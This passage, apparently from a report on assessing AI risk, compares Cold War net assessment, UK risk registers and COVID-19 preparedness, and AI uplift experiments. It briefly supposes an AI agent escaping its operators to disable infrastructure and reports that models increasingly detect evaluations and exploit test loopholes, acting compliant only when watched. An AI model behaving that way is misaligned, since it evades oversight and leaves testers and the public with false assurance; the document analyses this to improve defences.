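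Numbers did matter in some places. The Allies had fewer troops than the Germans in several sectors, including the one where Army Group A made the main breakthrough. The overall totals were misleading because Germany could choose where to concentrate its troops. Comparing the armies sector by sector would have given a better forecast, but only to someone who already knew where the Germans would attack.

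Numbers still matter. Skypek notes that states with larger forces have won most of their wars against states with smaller ones. Davis (1988), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the NATO/Pact Central Region Balance*, similarly notes that the stronger side eventually won the two world wars, the American Civil War and the Napoleonic wars. Strength in those cases meant the capacity to mobilise a whole country for a long war. A count of tanks on the first day is a much weaker guide to who wins the first campaign.

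### The balance in Central Europe

In the 1980s the Pentagon worried about a Soviet attack across the border between East and West Germany. The Warsaw Pact, the alliance of the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies, had 2.4 main battle tanks in the region for each of NATO's. Paul Davis, an analyst at RAND, recalled a steady stream of Pentagon briefings in which the only question seemed to be when NATO's defence would collapse. General Rogers, then NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said he would have to ask for permission to use nuclear weapons after a week or so of fighting.

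Three academics, John Mearsheimer, Barry Posen and Joshua Epstein, were more optimistic about NATO's chances. In his 1982 article "Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe", Mearsheimer relied on the three-to-one rule, which holds that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point of attack.

Davis shows how this local figure relates to the totals. If 40 NATO divisions and 60 Pact divisions are spread evenly over eight sectors, 5 NATO divisions face 7.5 Pact divisions in each. The Pact can then thin out its quiet sectors and mass troops where it means to break through. If it keeps 5 divisions in every quiet sector, matching NATO there, the arithmetic gives these local ratios.

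| Ratio over the whole front | Local ratio with two main thrusts | Local ratio with three main thrusts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 2.0 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |

Davis gives a slightly higher range, 2.8 to 3.5, for an overall ratio of 1.5. The Pact could reach that range only by accepting that it would be weaker than NATO in the quiet sectors. With either range, the table explains the Pentagon analysts' long-standing rule of thumb that NATO's chances were reasonably good below an overall ratio of about 1.5 and that a ratio of 2.0 was quite worrying.

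NATO could move troops too. If it moved one division from each of the six quiet sectors to the two under attack, it would have 8 divisions in each of those two, and the local ratio would fall from 3.0 to 1.9. The answer therefore depends on how soon NATO's commanders notice where the thrusts are and whether they can shift forces in time, which a count of divisions doesn't show.

In *Measuring the European Conventional Balance*, Posen (1984) called for a more careful measurement, arguing that NATO had to assess the present balance before it could spend its money wisely. He modelled NATO's sectors separately to test whether the defenders had enough troops for the length of front they had to hold. He also questioned tallies of combat divisions, because they left out the support units on which NATO spent heavily, such as those that repaired tanks close to the battlefield. Many Soviet divisions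 were at low readiness, yet NATO assumed that the Pact could mobilise such units quickly and that NATO's own members could not.

Epstein rejected fixed ratios and calculated losses and movement over the course of a war. He offered his method as an improvement on the Lanchester equations, an older way to model attrition. In their "square law" version, each side destroys enemy units at a rate proportional to its own surviving numbers. If A attackers each have effectiveness a, and D defenders each have effectiveness d, the two sides are evenly matched when

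a × A² = d × D².

Under the square law, 40 defending divisions need to be 2.25 times as effective, unit for unit, to draw against 60 attacking divisions. If they are only twice as effective they narrowly lose, and at 2.5 times they win. With three attackers to each defender, the defenders would have to be nine times as effective to draw, so anyone who treats three to one as the break-even point is assuming a very large advantage for the defence.

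In *Conventional Force Reductions*, Epstein (1990) later applied his model to arms control. In the model, NATO's security improved at each stage of a series of cuts. The last stage would have brought both alliances to equal force levels, 50% below those in the treaty then under negotiation.

Mearsheimer and Epstein argued about the three-to-one rule for several years in the journal *International Security*. The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) recounts that Epstein cited Trevor Dupuy's data on historical battles, Mearsheimer questioned the data, and Dupuy defended them in 1989, after which the editors ended the exchange. The institute's *Force Ratios* has since compared the rule with 752 division-level engagements from 1904 to 1991. In one group of seven, mostly from the First World War, attackers with slightly fewer troops than the defenders won two battles. Seven battles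 are too few to estimate a probability, but they show that attackers didn't always need a three-to-one advantage to win.

### Why the answers differed

Eliot Cohen, who had worked in Marshall's office, criticised Posen, Mearsheimer and others in "Toward Better Net Assessment" (1988). Skypek cites the article as a warning against relying too much on the size and position of forces, and for the view that an analysis is incomplete if it separates military decisions from political ones. Posen and Mearsheimer answered Cohen in the same journal the next spring.

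Davis, writing in the same year as Cohen, traces part of the disagreement to the meaning of "the balance". It could mean how NATO ought to fare given its troops and weapons, or what would happen if war broke out tomorrow, with surprise, quarrelling allies and mistakes. Davis complained that the simpler methods covered only the first and assumed the rest away, though he credited Mearsheimer with saying openly that he regarded such matters as separate problems. Kenton White later made a similar complaint in Military Strategy Magazine, that most analyses of NATO's credibility had neglected its existing policy, doctrine and plans. Mearsheimer's narrower question is easier to answer, but the critics had the stronger argument here because residual risk depends on what would really happen.

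But the broader question was very hard to answer. Davis and his colleagues ran simulated wars in which analysts often played one side against a computerised opponent. They would start with a plausible case in which NATO held the border, then change an assumption slightly. NATO could lose quickly if one ally mobilised late, an American corps arrived late, or a Soviet air strike on the first day went well. They could also turn a Soviet victory into a disaster for the Pact, for example by making Pact troops 25% less effective than expected. Changing only the assumed rate of losses, within a plausible range spanning a factor of two or three, could turn a Pact victory into a successful defence.

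Davis illustrated these reversals with charts that he called "purely notional", so readers couldn't check the underlying results. He reported that NATO did well in fewer than half the cases, but said he didn't know what "half" meant, because nobody could say how probable each case was.

Counting weapons also required judgement. The Congressional Budget Office, in *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance* (1988), scored divisions by their weapons before running its own dynamic model. But Leonard Sullivan pointed out that NATO had no accepted method for such weighting, in a paper for *NATO-Warsaw Pact Conventional Force Balance* (1988), a collection the US General Accounting Office prepared for Congress. Sullivan mentioned a Soviet proposal to trade 20 to 40 tanks for each Western aircraft, and asked what the right figure would be. He concluded that there were differing perceptions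 of the balance rather than a single balance.

Analysts also applied different standards to the two sides. Davis knew of no study in which the same experts had used the same measures to judge how fast NATO and the Pact could mobilise. He thought the true balance was much less adverse than the pessimists claimed, but found some of the optimistic papers "outrageously rosy". He noted that analysts in the early 1970s had considered an overall ratio of 1.5 dangerous, whereas a reader of the optimists might think the danger began at 2.0, "although the laws of war have not changed". James Thomson (1988), also at RAND, took the gloomier side in *An Unfavorable Situation*, dismissing remarks that the balance was "better than other people think" as having no analytical content.

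The war never came, so none of these forecasts was tested directly. Davis's practical approach was to draw a "fault tree", a diagram of all the ways NATO's defence could fail, and then look for measures to block each path. Several paths had little to do with how well NATO's troops would fare in a battle of attrition. Planners could use the tree to look for ways to strengthen the defence even when they couldn't agree on the odds.

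### The record of Marshall's office

The easiest of the office's judgements to check is a small one from 1974, about the Navy's claim that the Soviets could outbuild the United States. Marshall pointed out that American yards had produced 1,513,000 tons of naval ships between 1968 and 1972, a hard period for the US Navy, while Soviet yards had produced 511,000. These figures measure output, not the capacity to build in an emergency, but they put the burden of proof on the Navy.

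Marshall's judgements about nuclear war are harder to assess. Skypek quotes an August 1976 memorandum in which Marshall argued that the Soviets were eroding America's ability to deter them with the threat of destruction. Their missiles were becoming accurate enough to endanger American missiles in silos, and they were taking steps to protect their leaders, industry and grain reserves. Barry Watts, a former member of the office, told Skypek that findings from its 1977 to 1979 assessments went to the White House and into Presidential Directive 59, a 1980 order that called for more limited nuclear options and for the targeting of Soviet leaders. If Watts is right, the office changed policy, but only a nuclear war could have shown whether the Soviet precautions would have worked.

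The office also made long-range forecasts. In 1977 it identified Northeast Asia as a region of growing strategic importance to the United States. Events have borne this out, but the claim was broad enough to fit many different futures. In May 1994 Marshall wrote a memorandum on the "revolution in military affairs", the idea that computers and precision weapons, combined with new ways of fighting, would transform warfare. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011) reprints long extracts. Marshall called the revolution "a hypothesis or conjecture" and said nobody could foresee its character or outcome, though admirers often credit him with predicting it.

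In the same memorandum he warned that the Pentagon was paying little attention to major competitors who might emerge in 20 to 30 years. China's rise fits that forecast well. He also recommended cutting the size of the force further, if necessary, to free money for long-term work. That advice looks weaker after the long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which needed large numbers of soldiers.

Much of the praise for the office concerns its influence rather than its accuracy. Watts thought that its assessments had the most effect under Harold Brown, defence secretary in the late 1970s, and the least under his successor, Caspar Weinberger. He also said that Marshall had "subtle influence in many indirect and hard to nail down ways", a claim that hardly any evidence could refute. Skypek relied heavily on interviews with former officials, including people who had worked for Marshall, and many of the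 original documents were still classified when he wrote in 2010. Outsiders therefore can't count the judgements that turned out wrong, or tell whether the known successes are a fair sample or just the ones that people chose to release and retell.

### What carries over to AI

There is no agreed way to weigh a model's skill at finding software flaws against a hospital's speed at repairing them, just as there is none for weighing tanks against aircraft. An assessor of AI risk can also repeat the mistake that Davis found in estimates of mobilisation, by assuming that criminals will adopt a new tool overnight while defenders take a year. The remedy is for the same people to measure both sides in the same way and report how their answer changes with their assumptions.

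The Pentagon's analysts had some advantages that an assessor of AI lacks. Tanks take up space, warships take years to build, and a state's budget limits how many of either it can buy. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately leaves little for an outsider to count, and a government may not know how many groups intend to misuse such models, let alone their plans. But an assessor can download the same model that an attacker would use and test it against real defences, whereas RAND could not run experiments with the Soviet army.

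Some hazards, such as a badly configured agent, involve no opponent, so a wargame has no Red side to play. A fault tree still works for these hazards because it traces the ways a defence can fail, whether or not anyone is trying to make it fail.

The difference in speed matters most for trends. Net assessors usually built scenarios that looked 20 to 25 years ahead, and Marshall proposed 10 to 20 years of experiments with new ways of fighting. If small models keep catching up at the pace Puri measured, a comparison of AI attack and defence can go out of date before such a study is finished. Assessors would have to repeat a smaller set of measurements every few months, which would give them a less complete picture of each side.

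## What emergency planning shows about measuring preparedness

Civil emergency planners, unlike the Pentagon's analysts, have seen a real event test their estimates. In 2020, British officials had to use their plans for a pandemic. They had already described those plans, estimated how many people a pandemic might kill, and ranked it among the country's gravest risks for years.

### Scoring a reasonable worst case

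The UK government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. For each risk, the responsible department describes a "reasonable worst case", which is the worst plausible version of the event once officials have set aside very unlikely extremes. It then estimates the chance of that event and the harm it would do. (Researchers in Australia later borrowed the method for a panel study of AI risks.)

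The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) scores each risk from 1 to 5 on both likelihood and harm. Deaths and economic cost are two of the many indicators of harm.

| Score | Chance of the event | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
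| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

Officials group the indicators under seven headings, including disruption to essential services, environmental damage and public outrage, and combine them into one impact score. They then plot each risk on a matrix of impact against likelihood.

The matrix lets readers compare very different events at a glance, but it loses some precision. It scores likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for deliberate attacks because attackers can change their methods quickly. A 10% chance scores 4 in either case, even though it works out to about 5% a year for an attack and about 2% a year for an accident or natural hazard.

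The top band for deaths also has no upper limit. The worst case for pandemic influenza in the 2019 assessment was 820,000 deaths, which scores 5 for deaths on the scale above, the same as an accident that kills 1,001 people. A defence that prevented 800,000 of those deaths would leave the score at 5. This matters little for deciding which events deserve a plan, which is what officials mainly use the matrix for, but it makes the score almost useless for telling whether defences against the worst events have improved.

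### Whether the scores count defences

Some defences do affect the scores. For a deliberate attack, officials weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of the likely targets, so better locks should lower the likelihood score. For natural hazards, they use data and models, and records of past floods reflect any flood walls standing at the time.

Impact estimates depend on what each department assumed when it wrote its scenario. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, which covers preparedness, compares two infectious disease scenarios from the 2019 assessment. The influenza pandemic scenario had 820,000 deaths and 32.8 million casualties, equal to half the population. Officials said it left out any response measures because their effect would depend on the virus. The other scenario, an outbreak of a new infectious disease modelled on the SARS epidemic of 2002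 to 2003, had 200 deaths and 2,000 casualties, but for this one officials assumed that basic contact tracing would control the disease.

The influenza figure was close to gross risk, while the figure for a new disease was a residual risk, yet both went onto the same matrix. The death toll for influenza was 4,100 times the death toll for a new disease. Some of that difference came from the viruses and some from assuming that contact tracing would succeed, but readers could not tell from the two scores how much came from each. The Inquiry also found that officials did not always state what mitigation they had assumed.

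Planners do get information about defences alongside the scores. In a government method paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, officials explain that the summary of each risk lists the capabilities a response would require and the time recovery would take. The matrix does not show whether the country has those capabilities or how well they would work.

The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) attributes some changes since the last edition to efforts to strengthen resilience and to prevent and deter threats, but here too a single score can't show which ones. In the 2025 edition, for example, the likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure, an average over several scenarios, fell from 4 to 3. Fewer attackers, better guards or a revised reading of old intelligence would have produced the same drop.

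Scores can also change a lot when the risk itself has not. The 2025 matrix put the failure of water infrastructure in its lowest impact band. In 2026 officials moved it to the highest because further analysis had shown much worse effects on essential services than they had expected. An assessor who read this as a trend would wrongly conclude that Britain's water supply had become far more fragile.

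In 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned a review of the method. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of that review, recommends basing decisions on impact and preparedness, with less focus on likelihood. It also recommends that officials reassess a risk whenever the mitigations against it change. The Inquiry and several former chief scientific advisers agreed that likelihood should get less focus, on the grounds that governments also need plans for unlikely disasters.

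The Academy is right that preparedness is the missing quantity, but its advice about likelihood needs qualifying. Estimates of the chance of a rare event are often poor, so they should not be the only basis for deciding whether a risk gets a plan. But if two dangers would do equal harm and one is a hundred times more likely, a government with money for one defence still needs to know which is more likely.

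### Where AI sits in the register

British officials divide risks into acute ones, which are discrete events that call for an emergency response, and chronic ones, which erode the economy, security or way of life over years. They class AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance (the spread of germs that drugs no longer kill). The register stopped covering chronic risks after its 2020 edition, and the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) now assesses 26 of them. Officials think probability scores work badly for slow, systemic changes, so the analysis uses methods from futures research instead.

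The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which came out in July, covers 95 risks and scenarios. AI still counts as a chronic risk, but departments have to provide evidence of how chronic risks make acute ones worse. The accompanying guide gives cyber attacks as an example, since AI can automate them and lower the skill they require. The new edition also has entries for a cyber attack on water infrastructure, two kinds of disruption to data infrastructure, and "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024.

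This makes sense for AI-assisted attacks. A hospital that loses its records needs the same backups whether a person or a model wrote the attack code. But if the likelihood score for a cyber attack rises from 3 to 4, readers won't know how much of the rise is due to AI and how much to a hostile state with more money to spend, so they can't tell whether restricting AI models would do much good.

Loss of control fits less well as a chronic risk. An AI agent that escaped its operators and disabled a network would cause a discrete event with an emergency response, which is how officials define an acute risk. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include such scenarios, Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, made no commitment. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page, he said that officials keep all risks under review and that loss-of-control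 scenarios appear in a separate AI risk register at the science and technology department.

The method paper that the Inquiry published suggests why a new danger can be left out of the main assessment. To be included, an event needed at least roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year, or credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to cause it. Officials could also leave out a risk that they had too little evidence to assess, though they kept it under review. But a danger with too little evidence for a score also gets no planning scenario. Departments then have less reason to build the capabilities to deal with it or to gather the missing evidence, and for a new technology this can continue until the first serious incident.

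### Targets and gaps in the United States

FEMA asks American communities to measure the defence more directly. Communities first complete a Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment, in which they pick the threats and hazards that concern them most, estimate the effects, and set targets for what they would need to do. They then complete a Stakeholder Preparedness Review, in which they report how much of each target they could meet now and what is missing. According to WaterISAC, through which American water utilities share security information, communities have used a standard method since 2012 and standard wording since 2018, and a national version covers both the threats and the capabilities needed.

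A target has a number, a task and a time limit. Suppose a state decides that after a large cyber attack it must restore patient records at 40 hospitals within 48 hours, but it has only enough technicians for 12. It is 28 hospitals short and can meet 30% of its target. If it trains more people and can handle 20 hospitals the next year, the figure rises to 50%. Neither the shortfall nor the progress would necessarily change the score on the British matrix.

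The figures are only as reliable as the targets, though, and communities set their own targets and assess themselves. A state could close its gap by training technicians or by lowering its target to 12 hospitals. Officials who want a larger budget also have reason to report a gap, while those who want credit have reason to report none.

A share of the target also differs from e, the share of harm that a defence stops. If the 12 hospitals treat most of the state's emergency patients, restoring them first may prevent much more than 30% of the harm. If an AI-assisted attacker hits 80 hospitals instead of 40, the same 12 teams cover only 15% of them. Like a British impact score, the target depends on a scenario, which can become outdated even if the teams remain as good as before.

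In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 called for three separate pieces of work: an assessment of the hazards, a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and an exercise to test the strategy. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) belongs to the first, and covers asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change and AI. An assessor could use it to describe the hazards, but would need the strategy and the results of the exercise to judge how much harm the country's defences would prevent.

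### What COVID-19 revealed about the plans

The Inquiry found that British planners had relied on influenza as their only pandemic scenario. This was partly because officials tried not to include several scenarios with similar consequences. A severe coronavirus and a severe influenza would both fill hospitals and keep workers at home, so one could stand for the other.

But diseases with similar consequences can need different defences. The influenza plan was for coping with mass illness. A coronavirus, at least early on, called for large-scale testing, contact tracing, quarantine and perhaps border controls, and the planners had not worked out what skills and equipment these would take. The Inquiry called the absence of a coronavirus pandemic from the assessments a "fundamental error", because outbreaks of two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had made one foreseeable. Letting one AI threat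 stand in for others with similar consequences would be risky for the same reason. A criminal's attack and an AI agent that has escaped its operators might shut down the same power station and require the same repairs, but preventing them would take very different measures.

Leaving the response out of the influenza scenario also had a drawback. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the Inquiry that planners had assumed large numbers of people would fall ill and had not described how to prevent it. He called this a failure of "doctrine". Jeremy Hunt, his predecessor, agreed. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, said he "half" agreed, because it is also sensible to have a plan for when all else fails. John Edmunds, who models epidemics, traced the problem to the scenario, in which almost nobody did anything to stop the disease.

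Gross risk is a useful starting point from which to subtract the effect of defences, but here planners treated it as a forecast. The document gave a figure of 820,000 deaths with no defences alongside it, so the natural question was how to manage that many bodies. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, had written to the prime minister in October 2013 that departments used the assessment fairly well for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but that their use of it for prevention and mitigation varied. He raised the imbalance twice more with officials the following year.

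The scenario for a new disease had the opposite fault, because it credited a defence that nobody had shown would work at the necessary scale. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose tracers can follow up C new cases a day and prevent a share s of the infections that each of those cases would have caused. If there are N new cases a day, the share of all new infections that they prevent is

e = s × min(1, C / N).

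In an invented example, contact tracers can handle 500 cases a day (C = 500) and prevent 80% of the new infections that would come from those cases (s = 80%). At 500 cases a day, they prevent 80% of all new infections. At 5,000, they reach one case in ten and prevent 8%. If cases double every three days, the daily count grows from 500 to 5,000 in about ten days. A test during a small outbreak would support the 80% figure, but planners who applied it to the larger outbreak would overestimate the share of infections prevented by a factor of ten.

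Britain's tracing did prove too small. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in her statement on its *Module 2 Report* that flawed planning had left the test and trace system inadequate for a pandemic, which made a national lockdown more likely. Weakness in a cheaper layer of defence therefore made the country more likely to need a more expensive one.

Nobody had assessed the cost of lockdown in advance. In April 2022, a government board on pandemic preparedness observed that lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, and that the risk assessments still contained no full assessment of such measures. Lockdown is an ordinary example of Cremer and Kemp's point that a response can itself do harm.

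The most basic failure was that national risk assessments cited a plan that may never have existed. Successive assessments between 2008 and 2019 said the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS, but when the Inquiry asked for it, the government produced no such document. The only related plans to turn up were an interim one from December 2003 by one health agency and an internal plan for MERS from 2014 by its successor, which staff were not supposed to use outside the organisation. The Inquiry concluded that the claim "appears to have been a false assurance". For more than a decade, readers of the assessments could have counted the plan as a defence, though nobody had checked that it existed.

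Officials did run exercises, and at least one accurately assessed Britain's preparedness. Exercise Cygnus, in 2016, found that the country's capacity was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. The newspaper adds that no lessons were learnt. City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* quotes the Inquiry's milder phrase, a "failure to learn sufficiently" from past exercises. On either account, officials followed up poorly on an accurate finding. NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts, lists a weak connection between assessing risk and planning for it among the flaws that the Inquiry identified.

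False confidence also delayed action. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, Hallett said that all four UK governments had failed to appreciate the threat in early 2020, "relying in part on misleading assurances" that the country was ready. She called February 2020 a "lost month". A defence that exists only on paper can therefore be worse than an acknowledged gap, because people who know they have no defence may start building one sooner.

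Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit behind the assessments from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach. She told the Inquiry that no government can plan for everything, and that the system was supposed to identify capabilities that people could adapt quickly in an emergency. Her unit also lacked the staff for several pandemic scenarios, though adding one with a fast-spreading coronavirus would have taken little work compared with the harm the pandemic caused. Her general argument is sound, and it applies even more to AI, where the next danger may not resemble any that was planned for. But relying on adaptable capabilities makes their quality more important, and officials had failed to verify it.

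The Inquiry wants the governments of the UK to replace single worst cases with a wider range of scenarios. The 2022 assessment already had more generic pandemic scenarios, and the 2026 register gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a 5–25% chance and a catastrophic impact, with up to half the population falling ill. Those numbers describe the hazard more broadly than before, but they don't measure how many people contact tracers could follow up today.

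### Ranking whole countries

Some researchers have tried to measure the defences of entire countries. The Global Health Security Index scores 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, largely from published laws, plans and data. In its first edition, in October 2019, the United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. Within months, both were among the countries with the most reported COVID-19 deaths.

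Researchers compared the scores with outcomes across many countries, because two failures were too few to show whether the scores were useful. In early comparisons, countries with higher scores tended to report more cases and deaths. In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators published a study in *The Lancet* of 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. After adjusting for factors such as age, they found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. They did find that infection rates tended to be lower where people had more trust in the government and in each other.

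Comparisons of reported deaths can make well-prepared countries look worse than they are, because better laboratories raise a country's preparedness score and also help it record more of its deaths. Suppose country A has 1,000 deaths and records 90% of them, while country B has 2,000 and records 30%. A reports 900 deaths and B reports 600, so A appears to have done worse even though it had half as many deaths. Rich countries with high scores also tend to have older populations, which biases the comparison in the same direction.

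In *BMJ Global Health*, Ledesma and colleagues (2023), some of whom had built the index, tried to remove both effects. They used estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal period) and adjusted them for each country's age structure. On this measure, higher scores were associated with fewer deaths. The index's developers had also replied to early critics that it measures the tools a country has and can't predict whether its leaders will use them.

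The reply is fair, but it limits what the ranking can be used for. Leaders may not use the tools they have, so an assessor estimating e needs to know how likely they are to use a tool as well as how good it is. If a country's measures would stop 80% of the harm and there is a 50% chance that its leaders order them in time, the expected value of e is 40%. The sign of the correlation also depends on the adjustment for age and missing deaths, so the ranking is too weak to support a precise forecast for any one country. The individual entries, such as whether a country has a stockpile or a laboratory network, are still useful as a checklist.

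### Measuring a society's readiness for AI

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, apply the same kind of indicators to AI. They want developers and governments to assess the society that will receive a model as well as the model itself. The framework's three categories are vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. For cyber attack and for chemical and biological attack, they propose indicators such as these.

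| Category | Cyber attack | Chemical or biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of past attacks | Population health and density; ordinary hospital capacity; presence of terrorist groups; availability of dangerous materials and expertise |
| Coping capacity | Tracking of and response to incidents; supply of security specialists; speed of patching | Emergency plans; crisis services; trained responders; stocks of medical countermeasures |
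| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; products with security built in; stronger standards for critical infrastructure | Long-term preparedness; screening of orders for synthetic genetic material; protection of infrastructure |

Dividing the defence in this way shows when each part would help. A stock of medicines helps in the week of an attack. Screening orders for genetic material takes years to set up, but can then prevent attacks. A country with plenty of medicines and no screening would be better prepared to cope with a first attack than to prevent later ones. A single total for its defences would not show that difference.

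The boundary between vulnerability and coping capacity is less clear. Ordinary hospital capacity falls under vulnerability and emergency medical services fall under coping capacity, although the same nurses may provide both. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response. This definition is close to gross risk and would have removed the overlap. They decided it would be too hard to measure, which is probably true, but an assessor who adds up their indicators may count the same nurses twice.

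Several of the indicators are indirect measures of what they represent. Gandhi and colleagues suggest using the number of users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to estimate the supply of security specialists. This number is easy to get, but it also includes students, web designers and presumably a few attackers. Patching speed is a much better indicator, because faster patching gives intruders less time to use a security gap. Given the British experience with SARS, the most suspect indicator is one that records whether an emergency plan exists.

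Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data. They gave no overall score because the trial was meant to identify practical difficulties. The main difficulty was that nobody has defined how much resilience to AI risks would be adequate. Without that baseline or comparable results for other countries, they couldn't tell whether Australia had enough. Many of their sources were rankings, which only compare countries with one another, so even the top-ranked country may be badly prepared.

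For biological risks, they found the Global Health Security Index useful because it includes the detailed scores behind its totals. They found no cyber index with detailed scores that they could use, and much of the available information was out of date. Old data would be most misleading for cyber attacks, because AI's abilities there are changing fast.

The trial revealed specific weaknesses. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that Australia might benefit from better stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies, screening purchases of chemical and biological materials, more training for attacks that use them, and following good security practice more closely across government. As with Davis's fault trees, officials can act on this list without knowing the country's total score.

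They left out loss of control because researchers had not yet defined it in a way that lets anyone assess a society's capacity to deal with it. Other frameworks also lack a standard. In a foreword to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk are immature and have few quantitative benchmarks.

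Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could consider a country's resilience when deciding on safeguards, so that a model with some ability to attack networks might be a lower priority where cyber defences are strong. This use of the framework deserves caution because networks cross borders, and someone in a well-defended country can use the model against a hospital in a poorly defended one. The relevant defences are those of the places an attacker can reach. If the measured resilience were also wrong, as Britain's was, developers would be relaxing safeguards because of defences that didn't exist.

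### When a paper capability counts as a defence

A plan should not count towards preparedness until someone has found it, read it, and confirmed that the people and equipment in it exist. This is a low standard, but a national plan for SARS would have failed it. Outside experts review British risk assessments, challenging the evidence and looking for inconsistent scores, but they may well take a department's word that it has a plan. They need the right to ask for the plan and to telephone the contacts it lists.

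An exercise is better evidence because the defence can fail it, but how much better depends on how often it is repeated. A defence that passes ten out of ten independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence level that it works at least 95% of the time requires 59 trials without a failure. No government will hold 59 national pandemic exercises, so events like Cygnus are useful for exposing gaps but provide only weak evidence that a defence is reliable. An exercise also depends on its designers' assumptions, as RAND's 1987 game about a war in 1993 did.

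Defences against AI-assisted attack have an advantage here because they can be tested often. A hospital can restore a copy of its records from backup every week, and a company can send thousands of test intrusions at a filter overnight. The figure of 59 is then easy to reach, at least for one type of attack under fixed conditions. Performance against an attacker who changes methods after each failure needs a separate test.

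AI systems are also hard to test because, as Bengio and colleagues report, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Their concern is that testers might miss dangerous abilities, but the same behaviour would undermine a test of a defence if, for example, an agent stayed inside its permitted files only when it detected an evaluation. Checks on such a defence have to include observation in ordinary use, where the model has no cue that anyone is testing it.

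Past performance in a real emergency avoids the artificial setting, but it is evidence only about the load and the opponent in that emergency. Contact tracers who contained 50 cases of a slow disease have not shown that they can contain more cases or a faster disease. An assessor should record the conditions along with the result, including how many cases or attacks there were, how fast they came, and how recently. Beyond those conditions, the estimate of e should widen towards zero instead of staying at the tested figure. For the invented tracers, e is 80% at up to 500 cases a day. At 5,000, it is 8% unless someone shows that they can recruit more staff in time.

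The date of a preparedness test matters more for AI than for floods. The Academy recommends that officials review each risk as often as technology and society require, rather than at a fixed interval. If attackers begin to use a new model that finds flaws in hours instead of weeks, the drill a hospital passed the previous spring tested it against slower attackers than it now faces, and the hospital has to run the drill again.

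## Experiments on AI-assisted attack and on defence

A hospital drill tests the hospital's defence against an attack the organisers chose, whereas researchers running an experiment can vary the attack and the defence separately to see how much each matters. Some experiments on AI test only one of the two, but measuring residual risk directly requires testing an attack against a working defence.

### What uplift measures

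*Uplift* is how much better people perform a harmful or protective task with AI than without it. Researchers often give it as a ratio. If 10% of attackers succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it, the uplift is 3. The ratio depends on the defence that the attackers face.

| | No defence | Ordinary defence | Defence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 50% | 10% | 4% |
| Attackers with AI | 90% | 30% | 12% |

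AI multiplies attackers' success rate by 1.8 when there is no defence and by 3 against the ordinary defence. If both sides use AI, attackers succeed 12% of the time, compared with 10% when neither side does. Testing only one side would not reveal this small net increase. The 12% figure assumes that the defenders' AI stops 60% of break-ins by attackers with AI, the same share it stops when attackers don't have AI. It may do worse against attackers with AI, and if it stopped only a third of their break-ins, they would succeed 20% of the time.

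An assessor also needs the success rates with and without AI, because their ratio alone can mislead. Going from 1 success per 1,000 attempts to 2 is an uplift of 2 but adds only one success, while going from 500 to 750 is an uplift of 1.5 and adds 250. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio can't be calculated.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that isn't known to cause disease. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques,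 and the staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

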